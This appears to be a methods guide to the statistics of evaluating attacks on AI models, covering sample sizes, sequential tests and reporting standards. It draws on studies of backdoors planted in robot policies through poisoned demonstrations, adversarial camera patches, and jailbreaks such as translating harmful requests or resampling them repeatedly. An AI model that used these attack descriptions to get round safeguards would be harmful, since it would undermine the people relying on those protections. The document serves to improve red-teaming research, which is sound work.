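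The team needs to correct for multiple tests if it will announce a success when any of the four attacks works. If it will claim only that all four work, it can test each at the 5% level, because the claim could be made falsely only if every useless attack passed its test. However, requiring all four to pass lowers the study's power. Four independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 41% of the time.

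### Writing down the analysis

Before the first run, the team should save a dated document that names the main outcome, the test, the number of seeds and states, and the treatment of ties and missing runs. The test should match the replicate unit. For example, if the replicate unit is the search seed, the team can run a t test on one average drop per seed. The bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, does badly with few seeds. Colas and colleagues found that its false positive rate was about 10% with small samples, instead of the intended 5%. They first advised against using it with fewer than 20 seeds, and a year later raised the minimum to 50.

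Exclusion rules need care because an attack can itself cause a crash, so replacing every crashed run may discard the attack's most severe effects. Moutesidis allowed exclusions only when the scoring service was down at launch or the agent stopped before the first stage of its work had returned anything, and he excluded none of the 20 runs. For a robot, the equivalent is to replace a run only if the fault came before the policy received its first altered input, and to count later crashes as task failures.

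Even a careful plan may have to change. After 11 of his 20 runs, Moutesidis added the same sentence to the agent's instructions in both versions, because in one run of each the agent had accidentally overwritten every row of a database table instead of one. He logged the change and checked that the main result had the same direction before and after it. He reports six such departures from the plan in his paper, so readers can judge each one.

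A written plan also keeps a near miss from being reported as a success. In the third study, Moutesidis planned to show with 95% confidence that the full version keeps at least 90% of genuine findings. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence limit was 87.5%, so he reported that it had missed the target. If the true rate is 93.8%, a study would need about 340 independent findings to have an 80% chance of passing. The 81 findings came from only ten runs, and findings from the same run may not be independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than his limit suggests.

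## May runs be added, stopped early or combined with the pilot?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the team tests its results once, at the end. But results arrive one rollout at a time, and a team may want to act on them sooner. In the invented pilot, one more change from success to failure would have made the result significant. If the attack does nothing and the five changes so far were luck, a team that keeps adding states until one more outcome changes will still get a significant result half the time.

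### Adding runs until the result is significant

Statisticians call this optional stopping. Each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive, although the chances overlap because later looks include the earlier data. The table assumes an attack that has no effect, a two-sided test at the 5% level, and equal batches of independent seeds, with each batch large enough for its average to follow a bell curve.

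| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive | Threshold for p at each look that would keep it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 0.011 |

A team that kept adding runs and looking at the data would eventually get a significant result, even from a useless attack. A team that knows in advance how many times it will look can use the simple remedy in the right-hand column.

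The same thing happens with the exact McNemar test. A team that tests a useless attack after every discordant pair can stop at splits of six to none, eight to one, ten to two and so on. By the twentieth discordant pair, it has had a 10.7% chance of stopping with a false positive. If it tested only once, after 20 discordant pairs, the chance would be 4.1%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared robot policies in simulation. They repeated Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, as the trials came in, up to 500 per policy. This raised the false-positive rate above the intended 5%.

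Stopping because the results look hopeless can't create a false positive, though it can make the team miss a real effect. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a broken gripper, does no harm beyond reducing the sample size.

### Simon's two-stage design

Cancer researchers often need to drop useless drugs quickly without missing good ones. *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (Simon, 1989) gives formal "screen, then confirm" rules for small trials used to decide whether a drug deserves further study. These trials usually count the patients whose tumours shrink by at least half.

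The researcher chooses a success rate too low to be interesting, a target rate, and a limit on each kind of error. Simon then searched through the possible designs for the one that uses the fewest patients on average when the drug is uninteresting. For an uninteresting rate of 10%, a target of 30%, and limits of 5% on false positives and 20% on misses, the rule is:

1. Test 10 cases, and stop if at most one succeeds.
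2. Otherwise test 19 more, for a total of 29.
3. Accept the drug for further study if at least 6 of the 29 succeed.

If the true rate is 10%, the trial stops after the first stage 74% of the time and uses 15 cases on average. It ends in a false positive 4.7% of the time. If the true rate is 30%, the drug passes 80.5% of the time and is wrongly rejected 19.5% of the time, with about 15 of those 19.5 percentage points due to stopping after the first stage. A single-stage trial that requires 6 successes in 25 cases would also stay within both error limits but always use 25 cases.

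An attack team can use the same rule if a clean run almost never reaches the attacker's goal, since these trials have no control group. An attack with two successes in the first ten cases would go on to the second stage, where it would need at least four more in another 19 cases. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 11.5% chance of getting those four, and one that works 30% of the time has an 87% chance.

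Requiring two successes to continue improves on an older design by Gehan, which first tests 14 patients and continues if at least one responds. Simon points out that a poor drug with a 5% response rate passes Gehan's first stage 51% of the time.

Passing both stages is evidence that the success rate is above 10%, but not that it has reached 30%, because an attack can pass with six successes in 29, or 21%. The design also estimates the rate poorly. If the true rate is 10%, attacks that survive the first stage average 23% in that stage's ten cases, which is another form of selection inflation. Koyama notes in *Making Inference from a Simon's Two-stage Design in Phase II Clinical Trials* that such designs are mainly for making decisions, and Simon refers readers to special methods for confidence intervals after a two-stage trial.

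### If the ten cases share a seed

Simon's error rates assume that the cases are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose the team wants to know how well attacks from its search work on average, but tests only one attack, from one search seed, on all 29 cases. With a correlation of 0.1 between cases (modelling the attacks' success rates with a beta distribution), the false-positive rate rises from 4.7% to about 15%. The chance that the first stage leads the team to drop a search with a 30% average success rate rises from 15% to 26%. If the seed completely determined the outcome, all ten first-stage cases would succeed or fail together, and that chance would be 70%.

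The remedy is to run a new search for every case, which may take a lot of compute, or to limit the claim to the one attack. Even then, the first ten states should resemble the rest. Simon warns that a very small first stage may be unrepresentative when patients vary a lot. His alternative design for the same rates and error limits tests 15 cases first and at most 25 in total, and still needs six successes. If the true rate is 10%, it uses 19.5 cases on average, compared with 15 for the design that tests ten first.

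### A test that can stop after any trial

Simon limited his designs to two stages because doctors may have to wait weeks to see whether a tumour shrinks. A robot team usually knows the result within minutes, so it can use a sequential test, which allows a decision after every trial. *Beyond Binary Success* describes one called N-SCORE, which works with success or failure as well as graded scores. Applied to an attack, it goes like this:

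1. Before the first run, the team sets a limit α on the false-positive rate and a maximum number of trials. The evidence X starts at 1.
2. The team runs the policy once without the attack and once with it, and gives each run a score from 0 to 1.
3. It multiplies the evidence by a factor that depends on the difference between the scores:

X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ × (r_clean − r_attacked))

4. If X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit, the team stops and concludes that the attack lowers the average score. Otherwise it runs the next pair, until it reaches the maximum.

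The number ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the team must choose it before seeing the pair's results. It works like the share of a gambler's money staked on each bet. If the attack does no harm, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's money doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with $1 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, no matter how long the game goes on. The team may therefore check the results after every trial.

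With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair that changes from success to failure multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a pair that changes the other way halves it, and a pair that agrees leaves it unchanged. The invented pilot's five changes would bring the evidence to 1.5⁵, or 7.6, so the team would have to continue. Three more changes in the same direction would bring it to 25.6 and end the test. That is eight changes in one direction, two more than the fixed-size McNemar test needs, because this test lets the team look at the results at any time.

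With ξ at 1, five changes in one direction would have been enough (2⁵ is 32), but a single change in the other direction would have permanently set the evidence to zero. A team that picks ξ = 1 after seeing five such changes is cheating. N-SCORE adjusts ξ after each trial, using only earlier results.

The 5% limit is on the chance of concluding that the attack lowers the score when it doesn't. The paper's main theorem is worded as if the limit were on the chance that a reported effect is false, which can be much higher. Suppose a team tests 100 attacks, of which ten work, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It will report about eight real effects and four or five false ones, so more than a third of its reported effects will be false.

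### How many trials do sequential tests save?

STEP, a test that Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles only success-or-failure outcomes. It tracks the number of trials so far and the successes on each side of the comparison. Before the first trial, a program works out which combinations of these counts justify a decision. The false-positive rate stays below the chosen limit over the whole test, even in the hardest case, where the two success rates are equal. After each trial, the researcher looks up the current counts and either stops or continues. If the test reaches the maximum number of trials without a decision, the result is inconclusive.

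Snyder and colleagues applied the rule to completed sets of trials on physical robots to find out when it would have ended testing. The maximum was 50 trials per side in the first two rows of the table and 100 in the others.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per side before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One policy cleaning up a spill, with familiar and unfamiliar objects | 80% and 28% | 8 |
| Two checkpoints folding a towel | 92% and 56% | 19 |
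| Two policies putting a carrot on a plate | 76% and 68% | No decision |
| One policy putting a carrot on a plate, with two mixes of distracting objects | 68% and 59% | No decision |

The first comparison is the closest to an attack test because it uses the same policy under two conditions. The researchers could have stopped after 16 rollouts instead of 100. With a maximum of 500 trials per side, they would still have needed only 13. When the effect is large, a high maximum therefore adds little to the number of trials needed.

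Snyder and colleagues also claim that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. This matches their results on three simulated tasks, where STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total and the other two tests needed 554 and 578. Most of the difference came from one task, in which the policies succeeded 0% and 3% of the time. On another task, STEP needed six more trials than one of the other tests.

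*Beyond Binary Success* tested whether graded scores shorten the comparison further. It used existing data from two kinds of robot policy, one pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, the other trained from scratch on a single task. The data covered five tasks in simulation, with 200 rollouts per policy on each, and five on physical robots, with 50 rollouts per policy on each. The graded scores gave partial credit for completed subtasks, with six to eight possible values per task.

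| Method | Simulated rollouts | Rollouts on physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, graded scores | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older sequential test, graded scores | 604 | 260 |

The 70% saving mentioned earlier was in simulation. On the physical robots, N-SCORE used only 43% fewer rollouts than the fixed plan, and the older test did slightly better, so most of the improvement over STEP seems to come from the graded scores rather than the new test. The saving also depends on the size of the fixed plan, and the paper calls its choice of 50 rollouts arbitrary. STEP is the better choice when the outcome is only success or failure, since N-SCORE needed 1,488 simulated rollouts on the same data.

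*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines N-SCORE with a correction for multiple tests to compare several policies. Once one comparison is decided, its share of the permitted error goes to the undecided comparisons. With four policies, this method needed about half as many robot trials as a sequential test with the Bonferroni correction.

All of these tests need independent trials under constant conditions, even when a team stops early. In the towel and spill experiments, the researchers reached 50 trials by repeating five and ten starting arrangements, respectively, so the results are much weaker evidence about other arrangements. An attack team that repeated one deterministic rollout would have a worse problem, because every repeat would produce the same changed outcome and multiply the evidence again until it passed 20.

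### Confidence sequences

The intervals used so far are valid only if the team chooses the sample size without regard to the results. If the team checks the interval repeatedly and stops when it excludes zero, it stops when the interval is most likely to be wrong. In the ten-look example, the attack has no effect, yet the interval excludes zero on at least one look in 19.3% of studies.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn robot researchers against running rollouts until they have enough favourable outcomes and then using an ordinary confidence interval. For that situation they recommend a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The team can stop whenever it likes because the guarantee covers every possible stopping point.

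One way to build such a sequence for a success rate is to place bets against every possible rate p at once and keep the rates against which the bets haven't reached 20. If the bets are spread evenly over all alternatives, this leads to a short rule. After x successes in n trials, keep every p for which

(n + 1) × C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x) > 0.05

| Result | Exact interval for a fixed sample size | Confidence sequence at that point |
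|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 13% to 87% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 34% to 66% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 44% to 56% |

A confidence sequence is always wider than the ordinary interval, so a team that is certain to run exactly 100 cases and look once should use the ordinary interval. If the team may stop early, the ordinary interval is too narrow. A confidence sequence doesn't remove the bias in the observed rate, which tends to be too high if the team stops when an attack is doing well.

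### When may pilot runs count?

Simon's design counts the first ten cases towards the final 29, which looks like the very pooling that a careful team avoids. It is legitimate because the treatment doesn't change between the stages and the researcher fixes the combined rule before the first case. The error calculation includes every route through both stages. The same two conditions apply to an attack:

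| Situation | May the pilot runs count? |
|---|---|
| The team used the pilot to choose the attack | No |
| The team changed the attack, its settings or the success rule after the pilot | No |
| The attack was frozen, but the team decided how to combine the data after seeing the pilot | No |
| The attack was frozen, and the team had already written down the combined rule | Yes |

Breaking the first condition does the most damage. Suppose a team screens 20 attacks on ten cases each, tests the best one on 19 more, and applies Simon's final rule to all 29 cases. If every attack works only 10% of the time, the selected attack reaches the required six successes about 33% of the time, although the rule is supposed to limit this error to 5%. Restarting the two-stage design with fresh cases for the selected attack would bring the rate back to 4.7%.

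*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), a study with no attacker, kept its pilot results separate from its main results. It tested whether an AI agent could work out an altered law of physics from data, such as gravity that weakens faster with distance than usual. The pilot, with one run per condition, suggested that an agent could predict well with the wrong law, or find the right law and still predict badly. Chauhan used these results to design a larger study of 60 runs and define its categories of outcome. The paper reports the pilot results as background but doesn't add them to the replication count.

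Chauhan did not add them, even though only 23 of the replication's 60 runs had been attempted. Just two of the 22 graded runs used the familiar laws meant to serve as controls. Chauhan therefore described the completed runs and left out the planned significance tests.

A pilot can still guide the next study even if their results can't be pooled. *AnyRank* lets researchers use earlier trials to decide which comparisons start with a larger share of the permitted error, as long as they set the shares before collecting new data. If the earlier results are misleading, the test may take longer, but the error limit still holds. The benefit can be small. In one towel-folding comparison, good predictions from a video model reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

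The team in the invented pilot didn't write a combined rule before its first run, so its ten pairs can't count towards the 57 in the confirmation study. Leaving them out means running 20 extra rollouts. If the confirmation study then ends with a p-value of 0.07, the team can't extend it and test again at the 5% level. It can report the result as it stands, or plan a new study and report both. A team that expects to want more runs should choose a sequential test from the start.

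## What may be claimed at each stage, and what do published studies report?

A team that can't run a confirmation study can still publish its pilot if it claims no more than its runs support. The table lists six kinds of claim about an attack, roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One observed case | A clean run and an attacked run from the same state, with both outcomes checked |
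| A repeatable case | Several more runs of each kind from that state |
| An effect on the sampled states | Matched pairs from every state, and clean repeats to measure the noise floor |
| An estimated rate | A frozen attack, fresh states from a stated population, and an interval |
| A rate over new seeds or tasks | Several searches, training runs or tasks, whichever the claim names, and an interval based on the average result of each |
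| A ranking of attacks | The same cases, number of attempts and success rule for every attack, several searches per attack, and an interval for the difference |

A study doesn't have to follow the stages in order. It can estimate a rate over hundreds of states without testing any of them more than once. Ranking two attacks can also be easier than measuring either one, because a lenient judge may inflate both scores by about the same amount.

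### Sentences for the ten-state pilot

Suppose the team from the invented pilot returns to state 4, one of the five states where the outcome changed, and does four more clean runs and four more attacked runs from it. The team also repeats the clean run once from each of the ten states, and every repeat matches the original.

| Claim | Acceptable | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| One observed case | "From state 4, the robot completed the task in a clean run and failed in an attacked run." | "The attack made the robot fail from state 4." |
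| A repeatable case | "From state 4, all five clean runs succeeded and all five attacked runs failed." | "The attack reliably stops the robot." |
| An effect on the sampled states | "With one checkpoint, one attack and one output seed, five of ten outcomes changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. Ten clean repeats all agreed, so noise is unlikely to explain all five changes." | "The attack lowers the policy's success rate by 50 percentage points." |

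The first overstated sentence may well be true, but a single pair of runs can't separate the attack's effect from noise unless the policy is known to repeat perfectly. The second leaves out the state, so readers will assume the attack works from most states. The third applies a count from ten states to all states, although the attack could cause failures in anywhere from 19% to 81% of them.

### Four studies of attacks on robot policies

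Published studies are much larger than this pilot, but most of the extra runs vary only the initial state. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a policy. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed an optimized patch in the robot's camera view. The table compares these two studies with the benchmark by Li and colleagues and the study of altered instructions by Puthumanaillam and colleagues.

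| Study | States per condition | Evaluation seeds | Trained policies | Attack searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 500 (10 tasks, 50 starts each) | 1 | Apparently one per model and task set | No repeats reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 500 (10 tasks, 50 starts each) | 3 | Published checkpoints | Number not given in the main text |
| Li and colleagues | 200 trials on a physical arm; number in simulation not given in the main text | Not given | No repeats reported | Not given |
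| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | One rollout per case | 1 | Nine models, one checkpoint each | One per case |

Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for a new attack in every case, so their success rate averages over the luck of many searches. A study that uses one patch or one backdoor throughout does not average over that luck, however many episodes it runs.

### What 500 episodes cover

In one test, Huang and colleagues replaced five of 500 training demonstrations with ones in which the robot puts a cup on a plate despite an instruction to do something else. The trained policy was meant to work normally until the cup appeared. With OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, the robot put the cup on the plate in 86.4% of episodes when the cup was present and completed its ordinary task in 95.2% of episodes without it.

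Each of these rates comes from 500 episodes, 50 for each of ten tasks. The clean and triggered episodes share initial states and an evaluation seed (7 for π0 and π0.5, two of the four models). If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the 86.4% rate runs from 83% to 89%. This interval describes how well this one backdoored policy would do from other starts in the same ten tasks.

Using a single evaluation seed is a fairly minor weakness. π0 and π0.5 generate movements from random noise. If the program didn't reset its random number generator before each episode, the one seed gave each of the 500 episodes different noise, and a second evaluation seed would probably change the rate by only a percentage point or two.

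The 500 episodes don't cover:

- a second training run on the same data
- a second search for the trigger's colour pattern, size and position
- a different choice of five poisoned demonstrations
- tasks outside the ten

All 500 episodes come from one training run, so they are not independent evidence about the training method. If they are as correlated as Cowling's tests imply, they would provide only as much evidence as 5 to 31 independent episodes. This is a rough guide, because those tests involved other policies and no backdoor.

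Huang and colleagues tested four models on four sets of tasks. In all 16 combinations, their backdoor reached its target more often than two earlier backdoors, by at least 44 percentage points. One lucky training run could not produce 16 leads of that size, so the ranking looks sound even though no combination was repeated.

It's less clear why the new backdoor outperformed the two earlier ones. For OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers trained their own backdoor from a checkpoint that already performed the clean tasks well, but trained the earlier two from the base model's weights, a difference that more seeds would not remove.

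In the study, optimizing the trigger raised the target rate from 20.4% to 86.4%, and it would take strong evidence to attribute a change that large to luck in training. The smaller comparisons need more caution. One correction to the training procedure raised the rate from 74.6% to 78.6%. If the episodes are independent, that four-point gain has a standard error of 2.7 points before allowing for variation between training runs, so it could easily be chance.

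### What three evaluation seeds add

Xu and colleagues repeated their 500-episode tests under three seeds and reported averages with a ± figure. On OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the ± for their patch averages 1.4 points across eight results. Sampling independent episodes would by itself give a standard deviation of about 2.0 points between tests, or a standard error of about 1.2 for the average of three. The seeds therefore added no visible variation beyond this. This is expected if all three tests used the same patch, but three separate searches for a patch could also give similar results if luck hardly affected them.

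Such a ± can be far smaller than the difference between two laboratories' results. Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested an older patch attack called UPA on OpenVLA and counted failed tasks as successes for the attack. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, Xu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 98.9% ± 0.2, and Li and colleagues report 85.6%. The groups presumably made their own patches, and other details of the set-up may differ, so nobody can attribute the 13-point gap to the search alone.

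Li and colleagues also trained backdoors with different shares of poisoned data. On π0-fast, a variant of π0, their backdoor reached its target in 44.4% of trials on the spatial tasks with 2% poisoned data, 82.2% with 4%, and 41.1% with 10%. It's odd that the success rate halved when the share rose from 4% to 10%. An unusually good run at 4% or a bad one at 10% could explain the drop, but telling luck from a real effect requires training each version again.

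The paper also gives two results for the same backdoor on the object tasks with 4% poisoned data, 56.7% in one place and 43.3% in another. The 13-point gap may be a difference between two training runs or a mistake in one of the tables.

### How much do seeds matter for a ranking?

Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm tested four attacks on chat models. Success rates varied between seeds, but the configurations ranked in the same order. They conclude that researchers who only rank attacks needn't report the attack seed, but those who report a success rate should average it over at least three seeds.

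A ranking of attacks is more likely to hold under a different seed when the gap between their success rates is large. Suppose two attacks are each tested on ten independent prompts. If their true success rates are 80% and 50%, the weaker attack scores higher in about 4% of tests. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, it scores higher in about 22% and ties in another 18%. The Qualcomm result is therefore good evidence about attacks with large gaps, but little evidence about attacks that differ by a few percentage points.

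A success rate estimated from three seeds also has a wide margin of error. The 20-point spread in the Qualcomm tests corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 9 points, so a 95% t interval from three seeds would be about 21 points either way.

The one spread of 50 points is harder to interpret. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute it partly to their small set of ten prompts, but the confidence interval formula in their appendix uses 1,000. If they tested 1,000 prompts, a few borderline answers could not move the rate by 50 points, and the seed would matter far more than they suggest.

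Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, kept the seed fixed for their main test and changed the way they scored the answers. They ran eight attacks on three chat models with 50 harmful requests each. One family of attacks translates the request into a language that the model handles poorly, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It had the highest success rate of the eight under two scoring methods and the lowest under the third:

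| Scoring method | Successes in 150 cases | Rank among eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No standard refusal phrase in the answer | 144 (96.0%) | 1st |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 94 (62.7%) | 1st |
| A language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing | 4 (2.7%) | 8th |

The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The first method counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, but it gives the attacker nothing useful.

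Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of attempts each was allowed. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 attempts per request, and one that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32% with one attempt. With up to five attempts each, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, but both gaps are more than three standard errors wide, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain them. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not be the only cause.

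### Do the two findings conflict?

The two sets of data are compatible. Monteuuis and colleagues changed the seed but used only two judges, both from the Llama Guard family, while Nguyen and colleagues changed what counts as a success. A ranking can be stable across seeds and still be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake under every seed.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that attack rankings held when they required up to ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, and they call such rankings safe whatever number is required. That conclusion can't extend to scoring methods that measure different things. Their own data also give reason to doubt how far it extends, since raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points. Such unequal drops could reorder attacks that started with similar rates.

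A change in the success rule can reverse a ranking of attacks on robots too. Huang and colleagues compared GoBA, an earlier backdoor, with the one that Li and colleagues designed. On the spatial tasks, GoBA caused more task failures on all four models, but the other backdoor reached the attacker's target more often on all four:

| Model | Task failures: GoBA | Task failures: Li's backdoor | Target reached: GoBA | Target reached: Li's backdoor |
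|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95.8% | 93.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.6% | 87.4% | 7.6% | 14.8% |
| π0 | 88.2% | 82.8% | 10.4% | 22.6% |
| π0.5 | 87.2% | 80.2% | 16.4% | 23.8% |

Each ranking is correct under its own success rule, so calling one backdoor "stronger" is meaningless unless the researcher names the rule.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the policy. Li and colleagues tested two attacks meant to freeze the robot's arm: RoboGCG, which alters the instruction, and PGD, a standard image attack. Against OpenVLA, RoboGCG succeeded 79% of the time and PGD 17%. Against SpatialVLA, RoboGCG succeeded only 7% of the time and PGD 20%. A team that had tested only one policy would have to test others to discover this change in order, because more seeds on the same policy would not reveal it.

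Small software choices can matter as much as seeds. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on the same chat model while varying the template that formats the conversation, the rule for filtering forbidden characters, and the number format of the weights. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these set-ups, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they removed the standing instructions that precede a conversation, it fell to 47%. Two papers could easily report different rates for the same attack because of settings that neither mentions.

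### Is one working attack enough?

Many security engineers would say this dispute does not matter. An attacker chooses the case, so an average over all cases gives little protection, and one verified attack is reason enough to repair the policy. When Huang and colleagues tested their backdoor on a physical arm, the robot put an added blue cup on a plate in 46 of 80 trials, although none of its instructions mentioned that cup. The robot's owner should retrain it whether the true rate is 40% or 70%.

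A low success rate per attempt also does not protect a model if the attacker can keep trying. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, without any attack, the model refused them all. When they sent each request 100 times, their strictest automated scoring method found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand found a share of about 42%.

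The usual objection to tests that only look for a working attack is that almost every policy has one, so finding it doesn't tell an owner which weakness to repair first or which defence to buy. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to resist patches. The average failure rate under their own attack fell from 100% to about 66%, while the failure rate without an attack rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Working attacks on the retrained policy still exist, so a test that only looks for one gives the same result before and after retraining. From the failure rates, the owner can calculate that the defence is worthwhile if the robot meets such a patch in more than about 4% of its runs, assuming that all failures are equally bad.

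Comparing defences can take even more data than detecting an attack. Huang and colleagues tested four simple countermeasures on 500 triggered episodes each, and the backdoor's target rate fell from 86.4% to between 72.6% and 77.4%. If the episodes are independent, the 4.8-point gap between the best and worst has a standard error of 2.7 points, so even these two are hard to tell apart. Beyer and colleagues argue that unreliable tests helped hold back research on attacks against image classifiers for years, because researchers couldn't tell which defences worked.

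The security argument is right about when to act, and a team with one verified attack should tell the policy's owner without waiting for a larger study. But the argument doesn't show whether the repair worked. If the original attack fails after the repair, the owner knows only that one attack fails in one case, which is a very weak null result. The owner needs to run new searches against the repaired policy, on enough cases to put a useful upper limit on how often they succeed.

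### What a pilot report must state

Beyer and colleagues accept that small tests can serve as proofs of concept, but point out that poorly documented ones pass the cost on to other researchers, who have to rerun everything to make a fair comparison. Monteuuis and colleagues would require the judge's temperature and the number of harmful verdicts needed, and treat the seed as secondary. For a robot whose success a program checks, there may be no judge to describe, so the seeds and states matter much more. A pilot report should state:

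- **The claim:** one sentence naming the policy, attack, outcome and population of cases.
- **The policy:** the checkpoint, decoding settings, number format and software versions.
- **The seeds:** what each seed controls, and how many training runs, searches, initial states and output seeds the team used.
- **The cases:** how the team chose them, and which ones it excluded and why.
- **The selection:** how many attacks and settings the team tried before the reported one, and how many attempts each case allowed.
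- **The success rule:** its exact wording, who or what applied it, and how many labels a person checked.
- **The paired counts:** how many outcomes changed in each direction, as well as the two success rates.
- **The controls:** the results of clean repeats and of random changes of the same size.
- **The uncertainty:** an interval, with the replicate unit behind it.
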